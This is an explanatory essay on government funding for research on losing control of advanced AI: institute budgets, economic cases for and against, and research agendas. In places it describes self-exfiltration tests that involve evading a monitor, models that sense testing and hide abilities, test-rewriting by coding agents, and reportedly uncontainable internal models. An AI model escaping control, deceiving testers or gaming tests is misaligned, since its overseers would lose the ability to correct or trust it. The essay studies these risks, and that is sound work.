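# Should governments fund research on losing control of AI systems more capable than today's products?

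## What the research covers and which governments pay for it

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its overseers' intentions and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. AI safety researchers study how likely such situations are, how to detect them early and how to prevent them. Some work on the products that companies sell today, while others do beyond-product research, which is safety research aimed at systems more capable than any on sale. Such systems could act autonomously for long stretches, copy themselves out of their developer's computers, or resist correction.

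In November 2023, Britain set up a state institute for research on losing control of AI, and several other countries followed within about a year. People disagree about whether the budgets should grow and whether governments should employ the researchers themselves or pay others to do the work.

A model is the program that training produces, and its weights are the numbers set in the process. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. An agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that let it take actions as well as produce text.

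### Four lines of work

Measuring autonomy means testing how much a system can do without help. A tester might ask an agent to rent a server, install a program and keep it running for a day, then note where the agent gets stuck. An agent that gets stuck early and often is unlikely to escape human control, whatever its aims.

Self-exfiltration is an AI system copying its own weights to computers its developer does not control. Researchers measure this ability inside mock networks, which a successful copy cannot leave. The AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) is a research body inside a British government department. Its *Our Research Agenda* describes a set of 50 tasks for measuring the component skills a system would need to replicate itself across the internet. In one of the tests, a model has to move a model's weights out while doing a legitimate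 job, without a second model detecting the transfer.

Control research is work on limiting the harm an AI system could do even if it were misaligned, meaning that it was trying to do something its developers would object to. For example, a bank that lets an agent move money could cap each transfer and have a weaker, more trusted model read every instruction first and pass unusual ones to a person. These safeguards can help even if the bank doesn't know the agent's goals.

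Alignment research aims to make AI systems that do not try to do things their developers and users would object to. For example, a coding assistant whose program fails a test should report the failure, but it could instead quietly rewrite the test. Researchers try to train the assistant to be honest, then check that it stays honest when it has reason to think nobody is watching. As AI systems take on harder work, alignment research relies more on scalable oversight, meaning methods for judging AI work that is too hard for people to check unaided. In one such method, a model looks for mistakes in another model's proof and shows them to a mathematician.

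A safety case combines these lines of work into a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. As long as tests show that a model cannot work alone for long or copy itself anywhere, its developer can argue that it is safe because it lacks those abilities. Once the model can do those things, the developer has to argue that its controls are sufficient or that the model is aligned, and alignment is usually harder to demonstrate. Developers can therefore also use the tests to find out when an earlier safety argument no longer holds.

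### Two meanings of "beyond current products"

The phrase "more capable than any current product" can refer to an internal model, which a company has trained and may use itself but has not released, or to a system that nobody has built.

Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly already have models far more powerful than anything they have released. Mills (2026) reported this in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by the news site Axios on 24 November, citing more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. These sources are anonymous and gave no figure for "far more powerful", but neither company's spokesperson disputed the gap in the statements Mills quoted, and some of the evidence for it is public. An Anthropic mathematician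 used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had stood for more than 150 years. Mills also attributed some of the industry's worst safety incidents to unreleased models, including the hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

According to Mills, even these models have not yet surpassed human intellect in virtually every field. Some researchers have a separate worry about systems that do. One told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", and that many of the safety schemes used until now would then stop working.

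An internal model already exists, so testers can study it by experiment. They can run it, watch what it does and repeat the test after the developer changes something. Testers mostly lack frontier access, which is permission to study the most capable models and can range from sending them questions to inspecting their weights and training. They also need results quickly, because the company may already be using the model for its own work. The Anthropic spokesperson who answered Mills likewise said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

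Because future systems can't be tested yet, researchers work from theory, from small models deliberately trained to misbehave, and from experiments in which a weak model supervises a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a system more capable than they are. AISI's staff sketch safety cases for future systems and identify which new capabilities would make the argument fail. They then build tests to detect those capabilities. This work requires less access and more guesswork than testing current systems, and its findings take the form "if a system could do X, safeguard Y would no longer be enough."

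The border between the two keeps changing, since a system that nobody has built this year may be running inside a company next year. Mills reported a debate among researchers over whether companies should keep their future frontier models for internal use instead of releasing them. If they did, the strongest systems would never become products, and a government that examines models only when they are about to go on sale would never see them.

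### Testing, research and grants

A government can address loss of control by testing models, running its own research, or giving grants. Testing means measuring what a finished or nearly finished model can do. It requires access to the model and mostly yields knowledge about present systems. Running research means employing scientists to develop tests, controls and theory, which may concern systems that are years away. Giving grants means paying universities, nonprofits or companies to do that work, so the government needs fewer specialists of its own, but someone still has to judge the proposals.

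A common reason for spending public money on this research is that safety knowledge can be a public good, meaning that it benefits people who did not pay for it and one person's use does not leave less for others. Once published, a method for catching a deceptive model helps every developer who reads it, rather than only its owner.

Official budgets rarely separate the three activities, and they almost never separate research on present systems from research on future ones. The figures in the survey below are therefore less precise than they look.

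### Britain

AISI does all three and describes itself as the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security. The government pledged £240 million for the institute in its 2025 spending review, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. On 24 October 2026, the finance ministry promised AISI an additional £120 million for testing new systems, research and developing technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* put the additional funding at $161 million.

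The Treasury described AISI's £120 million as a single sum, so it is hard to tell how much will go to research on loss of control. The security part of the package also includes £165 million for biosecurity, £70 million for a centre that finds weaknesses in critical computer systems, and £60 million for AI-driven cyber defence. AISI's money is under a third of the total for these four items. The Budget followed on 28 October, with more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms combined, according to *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026). A reader who saw only the headline figure could easily overestimate how much Britain spends on loss-of-control research.

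The autonomous systems team at the AI Security Institute (AISI) does most of its work on loss of control. Autonomous systems are one of six risk areas in the institute's agenda, alongside cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, the manipulation of people, and the wider effects of AI on society. The team is investigating whether models could subvert "current and future control measures", and whether they are at all inclined to try. It borrows methods from nuclear power and aviation, such as fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from an accident and work backwards to the combinations of failures that could produce it. The team also plans to study which capabilities would make particular control techniques obsolete, to prepare for controls that developers have yet to apply.

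AISI tests current AI systems, including models that companies have not yet released, and part of its research concerns future systems. It also funds outside researchers through a grant programme, the Alignment Project. AISI does not publish all of its work, citing its sensitivity.

Britain also funds research through the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which backs long-shot science. Pinsent Masons put ARIA's share of the 2025 spending review at at least £1 billion, but that covers every field the agency works in. ARIA launched the relevant programme, Safeguarded AI, in 2024 with £59 million. The programme aimed to find ways of giving mathematical guarantees about what an advanced AI system will do in a critical setting such as an electricity grid. It is among the programmes in this survey most clearly directed at systems that did not exist when the money was set aside.

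### The United States

The American counterpart to AISI began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute and later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), probably because of a September executive order. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order told agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". The new name does not mean that the centre now studies systems beyond human ability. CAISI remains the more familiar name.

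CAISI's budget is small. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress asked for more, reports that Congress appropriated $1.85 billion for NIST, including $55 million for AI research and measurement, of which $10 million was for CAISI. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, put this at about an eighth of what the British institute receives in a year. That ratio fits the British figures if AISI's £240 million covers four years, which would be £60 million (about $80 million) a year, excluding the extra October funding.

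Congress has considered raising the amount. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would give CAISI a basis in law and authorise $20 million a year for it from fiscal 2027 to 2032. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew what the right figure was. The bill would only authorise the spending. Congress has to appropriate the money separately, and it had not settled appropriations for fiscal 2027 by late autumn. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* notes that science agencies were running on stopgap funding due to expire on 11 December.

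CAISI spends its $10 million mostly on testing. It evaluates advanced models and has a role in the administration's framework for examining frontier systems before deployment, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Companies take part voluntarily. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September.

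The centre's standing has also weakened. Reuters, citing the news site The Information, reported in October that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. In November the Associated Press found that the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. The lack of publication matters to the case for funding the centre, because unpublished test results may still inform officials but do little for outside researchers or for companies that did not take part.

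The most relevant American proposal for future systems was in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. It recommended a research programme on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), on AI control, and on making models robust against attack. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research funder, was to lead the programme, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation as partners. The proposed work was much the same as what AISI does in London, but the plan gave the programme neither a budget nor a starting date, and its status in late 2026 is unclear. CAISI has had little money to spare for it, since its $10 million has to cover everything else the centre does.

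### Europe, Canada and Asia

Programmes elsewhere are mostly smaller. Their published figures tend to be the sums announced at the outset, so they indicate rough scale, not current budgets.

The European Union's AI Office, which the European Commission opened in 2024, is mainly a regulator. It supervises the makers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. The code of practice that accompanies the law, published in July 2025, lists loss of control as one of four risks that the makers of the most capable models must assess. To bring in outside expertise for this work, the Commission issued a tender in 2025 worth about €9 million, with one lot for loss of control and others for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. This money is for testing the models that companies bring to market today.

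Canada opened its own AI safety institute, also abbreviated CAISI, in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. Part of the money funds grants through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, and part pays for work at the National Research Council. Such grants can fund alignment research on future systems, but the budget averages C$10 million a year for all of AI safety. Japan created an AI Safety Institute in February 2024 within its Information-technology Promotion Agency. Its early output was mostly guides to evaluating existing models and attacking them to find flaws. Singapore chose the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI safety institute. The centre had started in 2022 with S$50 million for research on trustworthy technology in general.

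China has no single equivalent of AISI. Several state-backed organisations share the work, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which also builds models. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework for managing frontier risks that includes loss of control. Researchers at Fudan University, a public university in Shanghai, have run experiments on self-replication. Outsiders cannot readily work out how much of these institutions' money goes to safety. The Shanghai laboratory is also hard to classify under the distinction between state and company research, because the state pays for both capabilities and safety work there.

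### What the 2026 Singapore Consensus asks for

Singapore's largest contribution may be as a host. On 18 and 19 May 2026, it brought together more than 100 participants from 13 countries to agree on what safety researchers should work on. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), published in July, sorts the priorities into seven policy areas, including cyber misuse, biological and chemical security, child safety and open-weight models. The last area covers both loss of control and the oversight of AI development as AI systems do more of that development themselves.

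The document has no signatories. It has a steering committee and a list of contributors, who took part in their individual capacities, so it commits neither their employers nor their governments. The steering committee includes Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known scientists to have warned about loss of control, as well as Andrew Yao and Xue Lan of China and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. They also include people from AISI, the EU AI Office, the Japanese and Korean institutes and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, but nobody from CAISI.

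On loss of control, the priorities run as follows:

- tests that still work when a model can tell that someone is testing it, and might therefore understate its abilities or hide its misalignment, with secure access for independent testers
- assessments of whether models can undermine control and whether they tend to, together with red lines clear enough to apply in practice
- ways to verify that the AI systems that developers use to supervise other AI systems are themselves trustworthy
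- keeping a model's written reasoning honest and readable, so that people can monitor it
- the use of AI systems that do not act on their own as guardrails for agents that do
- measures of how far AI development has been automated, and secure channels through which outside authorities can learn of internal deployments above regulatory thresholds

Most of this research concerns systems that already exist. Models that recognise when they are being tested are already a problem, and Casper and Mindermann call abilities and behaviours that undermine control a major challenge to safety testing in practice, as well as an early warning of worse. The item about internal deployments concerns models that companies have not released, and it is hard to see who other than governments could provide that channel. Only some of the work on red lines and on trustworthy AI supervisors concerns systems nobody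 has built, and even that work starts from something developers do now. This weakens a common view that loss-of-control research is speculation about machines of the distant future.

Budget totals for "control" research depend on how the term is defined. Casper and Mindermann use it for any monitoring of a finished system with intervention where needed, whether or not researchers assume the system might be working against its overseers. That definition includes ordinary content filters. A government using it could truthfully report a large programme of "control" research while funding almost no research on what happens if the model is misaligned.

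The contributors argue that safety research needs more public and private money because investment in capabilities continues to outpace it. They also concede that developers could have prevented many recent incidents by using existing methods, a problem of incentives that research funding does not solve. They leave open how companies and states should divide the work, since the document is a scientific agenda rather than a policy.

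## The case for state research: companies have reason to discount the risk

Supporters of state research argue that spending on safety lags behind spending on capabilities because of the incentives companies face. Even a careful company, they say, gets only part of the value of its safety research, would pay for only part of the damage from a disaster, and is under pressure to release its products before its rivals do. Companies could still spend and publish more on safety than these incentives suggest.

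### Research that rivals can use without paying

In *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959), the economist Richard Nelson explained why companies spend too little on research with no product in view. Such research contributes to later inventions, but nobody can predict which ones, and other firms will come up with many of them. The company that paid for the research therefore collects only a fraction of its value, perhaps decades later. It stops spending once that fraction no longer covers the cost, even if the benefit to everyone would cover it many times over.

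Kenneth Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gave three reasons why private firms underinvest in research. The work is risky, a firm can keep only part of what a discovery is worth, and a discovery costs the same to make however many firms use it. He expected the shortfall to be largest for basic research. A firm can keep more of the value through patents or secrecy, but then others make too little use of the knowledge. Arrow concluded that society would get the right amount of research only if government, or some other body not run for profit, paid for it.

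Suppose an AI company spends $200 million learning how to detect when a model hides its abilities from testers. Publishing the method gives it to rivals for free, but keeping it secret leaves them testing with worse tools, and one of their models may escape. Society would like the company to do the research and share it, but companies don't normally give away expensive discoveries.

Nelson returned to his argument decades later in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Research"*. He thought most of it had held up, but he had been wrong to suppose firms could not patent basic results. Some had, and he saw this as a new problem because the results are most useful in the public domain.

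The argument applies less well to safety research than to chemistry. A chemical firm loses sales when a rival copies its discovery, but an AI company loses little when a rival copies its method for catching a deceptive model. It may even gain, since an accident at one company could hurt all of them. Companies therefore have some reason to publish safety work they have already done, but less reason to pay for new work, because each would be better off if another company paid for it.

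A company can also recover part of the spillover by charging the people who benefit. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that supplies several competing firms for a subscription fee and whose safety spending makes all of their products safer. The return on that spending rises with the number of firms the provider serves. The firms cut their own safety budgets in response to the provider's spending, but total investment does not fall. Subscriptions recover only the benefit to customers, because rival developers and the bystanders whom a loss of control would harm do not pay them.

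### Harm larger than the company

The legal scholar and economist Steven Shavell described a separate problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Liability deters carelessness because people who cause harm expect to pay for it. Someone who owns $50,000 and could cause $5 million of harm can lose only the $50,000, so the other $4.95 million gives them no reason to take more care. They also have less reason to buy insurance, since much of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

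*Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies Shavell's point to start-ups that sell AI-generated legal advice and have little money compared with the damage that bad advice can do. The largest AI companies have far more money than these start-ups, but losing control of an AI system could also do far more damage than bad legal advice. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argued that some disasters would bankrupt any developer and that the worst would leave no court to award damages.

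Research that reduces the risk can be worth far less to a company than to society, as an example with hypothetical round numbers shows. A company worth $1 trillion has a 0.1% chance of causing $100 trillion of harm, which is somewhat less than the world economy produces in a year. The expected harm is $100 billion, so research that halves the chance is worth $50 billion to society. The company can lose no more than its $1 trillion, so its expected loss is $1 billion and the research is worth $0.5 billion to it. If the research cost $2 billion, the company would turn it down, although society would get back 25 times the cost.

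The hundredfold difference comes only from how large the harm is relative to the company. The probability cancels out, so people who disagree about how likely a disaster is can still agree that the company undercounts it. The difference also grows with the harm. If courts held the company fully liable, it would pay the whole cost of any accident up to $1 trillion, and its interest would match society's. Above that, it has no financial reason to prefer preventing a $100 trillion disaster to preventing a $1 trillion one. Research on loss of control aims to prevent the largest harms, where the company's incentive is weakest relative to the harm.

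The gap widens further when other companies also use the research. If four such companies face the same risk and all adopt the research, society gains about $200 billion, while the company that paid for it still saves $0.5 billion of its own expected losses, plus whatever it gains from safer rivals.

Even the $0.5 billion figure is too high if a company expects to escape blame because nobody can prove which system caused the harm. But a disaster would also harm executives and staff, some of whom have warned about loss of control for years. A founder who fears a disaster may spend more than the company's finances justify, though shareholders and competitors limit how much more.

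### Competition and the next release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two reasons to doubt that companies do enough to reduce risk: many harms fall on third parties, and firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind firms that put speed first. Companies still have reason to fund safety work that helps their next release. Training a coding agent to follow instructions, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell. But research on how people could supervise a system that nobody has built yet doesn't help a launch in six weeks, and it may use the same researchers and chips.

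*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises two results from economists' models of the AI race. Armstrong and colleagues showed in 2016 that a prize for arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues showed in 2026 that when an industry splits into more firms, a fixed pool of resources shifts towards speed.

Competition can also increase investment in safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, competing firms invest more in safety than would be best for the industry's profits, because each is trying to outdo the others. But competition also lowers their profits, which leaves them less to invest. Firms can compete on safety only if customers can tell which products are safer. Customers can recognise the danger when a chatbot gives harmful medical advice, but they can hardly judge how likely a model two generations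 from now is to resist correction. Competition over safety therefore probably favours the problems that customers can already see.

Most people who build these systems think safety gets too little attention. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites a survey of machine learning experts in which 70% wanted safety research to have more or much more priority. When the question gave biased AI decisions as an example of a safety problem, a similar share wanted higher priority, but fewer chose "much more". This is consistent with respondents seeing a larger shortage of research on rarer and more serious harms, though the survey measured opinions rather than spending.

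### How much Jones thinks society should spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks what share of national income people should give up to lower the chance that it kills everyone.

He began with the roughly $10 million at which American agencies value a life when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to a person, more than a year of American GDP per head. He also compared AI with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit it, mostly by cutting economic activity.

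In Jones's model the risk arises once, at the end of a period of several years, and people can spend money beforehand to reduce it. The best share of GDP to spend, *s*, satisfies

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \eta \times \delta \times V$$

Here *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, *δ* is the risk, and *V* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Jones first used cautious values of 0.01 for *η*, 1% for *δ* and 180 for *V*. Their product is 1.8%, which would already justify spending somewhat under 2% of GDP.

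His full baseline is less cautious. It has these assumptions:

- The risk of extinction is 1% if nobody spends anything, and it arises ten years from now.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Devoting one whole year's GDP to the problem would remove half of the removable part.
- People care only about their own lives, and not about future generations.

The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP in each of the ten years, which would still leave a risk of 0.67%. The best level of spending falls to 8.3% of GDP if the initial risk is 0.5%, and rises to 29.5% if people give even modest weight to one future generation.

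Jones then ran the model 10 million times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in a third of them.

These results depend on the value of life, which is so high that even a small risk to everyone justifies heavy spending, and on whether the spending works. By Jones's approximation, spending is worthwhile only if its effectiveness, multiplied by the number of years and by what people would pay to eliminate the part of the risk that can be removed, exceeds one. In the baseline, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3, so the first dollar buys about three dollars' worth of safety. If the spending is one-fifth as effective, the product is 0.6 and the best amount to spend is zero. The best amount is also zero if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%.

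Nobody has measured that effectiveness. Jones assumed it was equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 99%, which fairly represents ignorance but isn't evidence that safety research works. His estimate is better read as saying that present budgets are much too small if research can remove a reasonable part of a risk of around 1%. He told Gilson (2026) that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, about 31,000 times CAISI's $10 million. But "mitigation" in the model covers anything that lowers the risk, not only research, and safety science has nowhere near enough researchers to use $310 billion.

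Growiec and Prettner (2025) reached an even higher figure in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They found that even if the risk is as low as 1%, a planner acting for society would give up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid it. This figure is the value of eliminating the risk completely, whether or not anyone knows how to do so, while Jones's accounts for the chance that spending achieves little.

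Neither calculation shows who should do the research. Jones thinks that AI companies' decisions impose huge costs on others and that the result is almost certainly inefficient without intervention. He ends by asking which policies would help.

### Problems that hold up a release, and problems that don't

Companies have more reason to neglect some safety problems than others. In *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, drew a distinction that helps predict which ones they will neglect. A problem is legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they probably won't release a system, or allow its release, while the problem looks unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or commonly overlooked, so they are likely to go ahead even if it remains unsolved.

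If a model explains to a journalist how to make a weapon, the problem is legible. The company can't comfortably sell the model until the problem is fixed, so the fix pays for itself in earlier revenue. Solving an illegible problem costs just as much but doesn't bring the release forward. Dai's follow-up, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, lists possible examples of illegible problems. One is that AI systems may need to be good at philosophy before people can safely rely on them to do safety research. Another is that highly coordinated AI systems could concentrate wealth and power. Neither would show up in an ordinary test before release. A commenter on the post concluded that alignment work inside companies will almost by definition concern legible problems.

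Dai goes further. He thinks that solving legible problems may be useless or even harmful, because it brings forward the release of powerful systems and leaves less time for everything else. He also thinks that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it. If he is right, a state institute could do a great deal of good without solving any problems, by building tests or demonstrations that make an obscure worry too clear for a board of directors to ignore.

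Several commenters disputed the premise that leaders delay releases when they can see a problem. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok produced Nazi material in the "MechaHitler" incident. If visible problems don't delay releases, companies have less reason to solve those too, and would neglect more problems than Dai's distinction implies.

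Dai also set out a reply, which he attributes to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that some obscure problems can't be solved until more visible ones are. Researchers may have to learn how to align today's models before they can work out how to supervise much stronger ones, so a company that works only on its products could still be contributing to that later work. This is plausible for scalable oversight, but less so for Dai's worry about concentrated power, which better product safety would do little to address.

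The distinction also creates a difficulty for state research. Dai's definition covers policymakers as well as company leaders, and he expects problems illegible to them to be illegible to funders and researchers too. A minister who can't see why a problem matters won't fund work on it. Officials have no launch date to protect, so they have one less reason to overlook such problems, but the problems are no easier for them to understand.

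### The British government's statement of the case

AISI's directors, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026), argued for government action in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, dated 29 November. They wrote that nobody yet knows how to make sure a model always does what its developers want, and that there is no reliable evidence that present safety techniques will be good enough for much more capable systems. Faisal (2026) reports both statements in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, and the second also appears in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

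They worried mainly that, because companies now use AI systems to build the next models, development could speed up and pass increasingly to AI systems just as people become less able to monitor it. Faisal's evidence included Anthropic's figure that AI led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. AISI had also tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as a reviewer of other transcripts. The model missed known safety violations in 19% of them, and in 51% when it could also see written reasoning. In 85% of runs it suspected that somebody was testing it.

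The directors believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that on the current course AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham read this out the next day to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. The Straits Times attributed to the letter the statement that AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", but in the transcript that Byrne (2026) published in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, those are Burnham's own words. The directors had said that how far this process would go was highly uncertain.

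Nelson, Arrow and Shavell explain why a company might decline to pay for research or keep the results to itself. De Zoete and Burnikell argue instead that the necessary knowledge doesn't exist. A government could require companies to use an adequate method if they already had one, but if nobody has one, somebody has to do the research first. AISI does such research and depends on the government for its budget, so its directors have an interest in the conclusion. But Burnham told the committee he had heard similar concerns from people at the leading AI companies, some of whom had said that intervention was needed.

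His response was mostly about rules and diplomacy. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) set out four "guardrails" for other governments to adopt:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
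- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham wants the G20 to agree on these in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. He also set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered AISI's expertise to companies and other countries.

If AISI's directors are right about the state of the science, only the item about stepping in clearly depends on discoveries not yet made. The Prime Minister's Office cited £500 million of funding from the Budget, but that sum also covers cyber defence, and the office again gave no separate amount for research on loss of control. The government has therefore accepted its institute's description of the problem more clearly than it has committed to state research as the remedy.

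### From too little research to state research

If companies spend too little on research on loss of control, somebody should pay for more, but officials wouldn't necessarily choose better projects. Arrow himself recognised that a government paying for research would still have to decide how much to spend and how to get good work for the money. A government that wants AI companies to invest in its country may not welcome a finding that their next models are unsafe, and ministers can more easily defend a test that will be ready before an election than a theory that may take ten years. These pressures differ from a company's, and may be weaker, but they could also steer money away from the most neglected problems.

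A single government would undercount the benefits too, though by less than a company. In the illustrative example, research worth $50 billion to the world was worth $0.5 billion to the company. If the harm would fall on countries in proportion to their output, the same research is worth $1.5 billion to Britain, which produces about 3% of world output, and $12.5 billion to the United States, which produces about a quarter. Either country would gain by paying for a $1 billion project that the company would refuse, but each would gain more if the other paid. Agreements between governments to share the costs therefore make sense for the same reason that public funding does.

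Companies might also keep racing even if governments fund more safety research. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-maximising firms that continually choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate that they don't affect. Without a government, the firms can sometimes keep to a safe pace, but both may still race even when safety knowledge advances almost as fast as the fastest possible development.

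### Changing the incentive instead

If companies don't pay for the harm they risk, a government could make them pay. Weil proposes that when an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk the developer took. Developers would then have a financial reason to study loss of control, and they could choose the projects themselves, with full access to their own models. But the proposal depends on smaller accidents happening before a catastrophe, so that courts have a chance to impose the damages.

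Compulsory insurance works even without an earlier accident to serve as a warning. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argued for frontier AI rules similar to those for nuclear power, where operators must carry insurance for accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* predicts that insurers would require minimum safety measures because, unlike AI companies, they don't have to choose between safety research and the next product. Trout limited his proposal to losses that are catastrophic but still insurable. All the world's insurers together couldn't pay out $100 trillion, so insurers, like AI companies, have reason to discount the risk of harm on that scale.

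Another weakness of ordinary negligence law is that it depends on knowing what a careful developer would do, and nobody knows this yet for systems that may resist correction. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses proposals under which a developer who met the standard of care would not be liable. Courts could end up treating common practice as meeting that standard, which would give companies little reason to improve on it.

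Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) argues that regulation tends to work better than liability when the people who cause harm couldn't pay for it or would probably escape a lawsuit. Liability tends to work better when they know more about the risk than a regulator does. A frontier AI company couldn't pay for the worst outcomes and might never face a claim, but it also knows far more about its models than any regulator, so Shavell's test doesn't clearly favour either approach.

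A regulator could also require companies to do the research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) modelled a rule that makes an AI company move computing power into safety research. In his starting scenario, the company uses 50% of its computing power for capabilities research, 45% for customers and 5% for safety research. It takes 18 months to go from automated coding to AI that outperforms the top experts. The regulator takes computing power from customers, especially early on, so they receive 11.5% less service over those months. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger starts lower. Gan presents these figures as results of a scenario built on judgments about risk, so they are not estimates of the real danger.

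Such a rule would be hard to enforce. Cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, but safety research is much harder to tell from capability research, and the same project can be both. A company could meet its quota by relabeling product work as safety work. To catch this, the regulator would need scientists who can judge the research, and probably some who do it. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has such scientists but has not sought the power to enforce such a rule. It wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, but that it does not seek to mandate requirements for developers.

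The alternatives therefore work least well on harms too large for anyone to pay for and on problems that courts, insurers or regulators can't yet recognise, which is where the case for public research is strongest. They could still improve companies' work on nearer and more visible risks. Jones has suggested funding safety research with a tax on the specialised chips that train and run AI models. This would combine the two approaches, since the companies would pay while somebody else, not necessarily a civil servant, chose the projects.

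## The case against: companies are better placed, or it is too early

Some people who want more safety research think the companies that build the models should do it, rather than the state. Others would accept a state laboratory but want it to study the AI systems people already use. These objections are independent. Someone who thinks research on loss of control is urgent can still want to leave it to Anthropic, and someone who distrusts AI companies can still want a public institute to spend its money on medical chatbots and fraud.

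### What companies have that a state laboratory lacks

A company that trains frontier models has the strongest models, the chips for large experiments, and many of the people who know how the training works. If a researcher there suspects that a reward used in training teaches a model to hide its mistakes, she can change the reward, retrain the model, compare the two versions and put the better one into the next release. An outside researcher can usually only query the finished model. If he finds the same problem, he has to persuade the company to look for the cause.

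Anthropic gave this kind of access as a major reason for its own existence. The company argued in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that science rarely moves fast without close contact with the thing it studies, and that small models are a poor substitute for large ones. It gave four reasons:

- The most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability.
- Some safety methods work only with large models. One example is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a person judges.
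- Researchers need to see how safety methods change as models grow, because their concern is with future models.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of this will probably have to come from large models.

Model size can matter when testing debate. A small model may be unable to find the flaw in its opponent's argument, so a failed debate between small models is little evidence of whether the method would work with better debaters.

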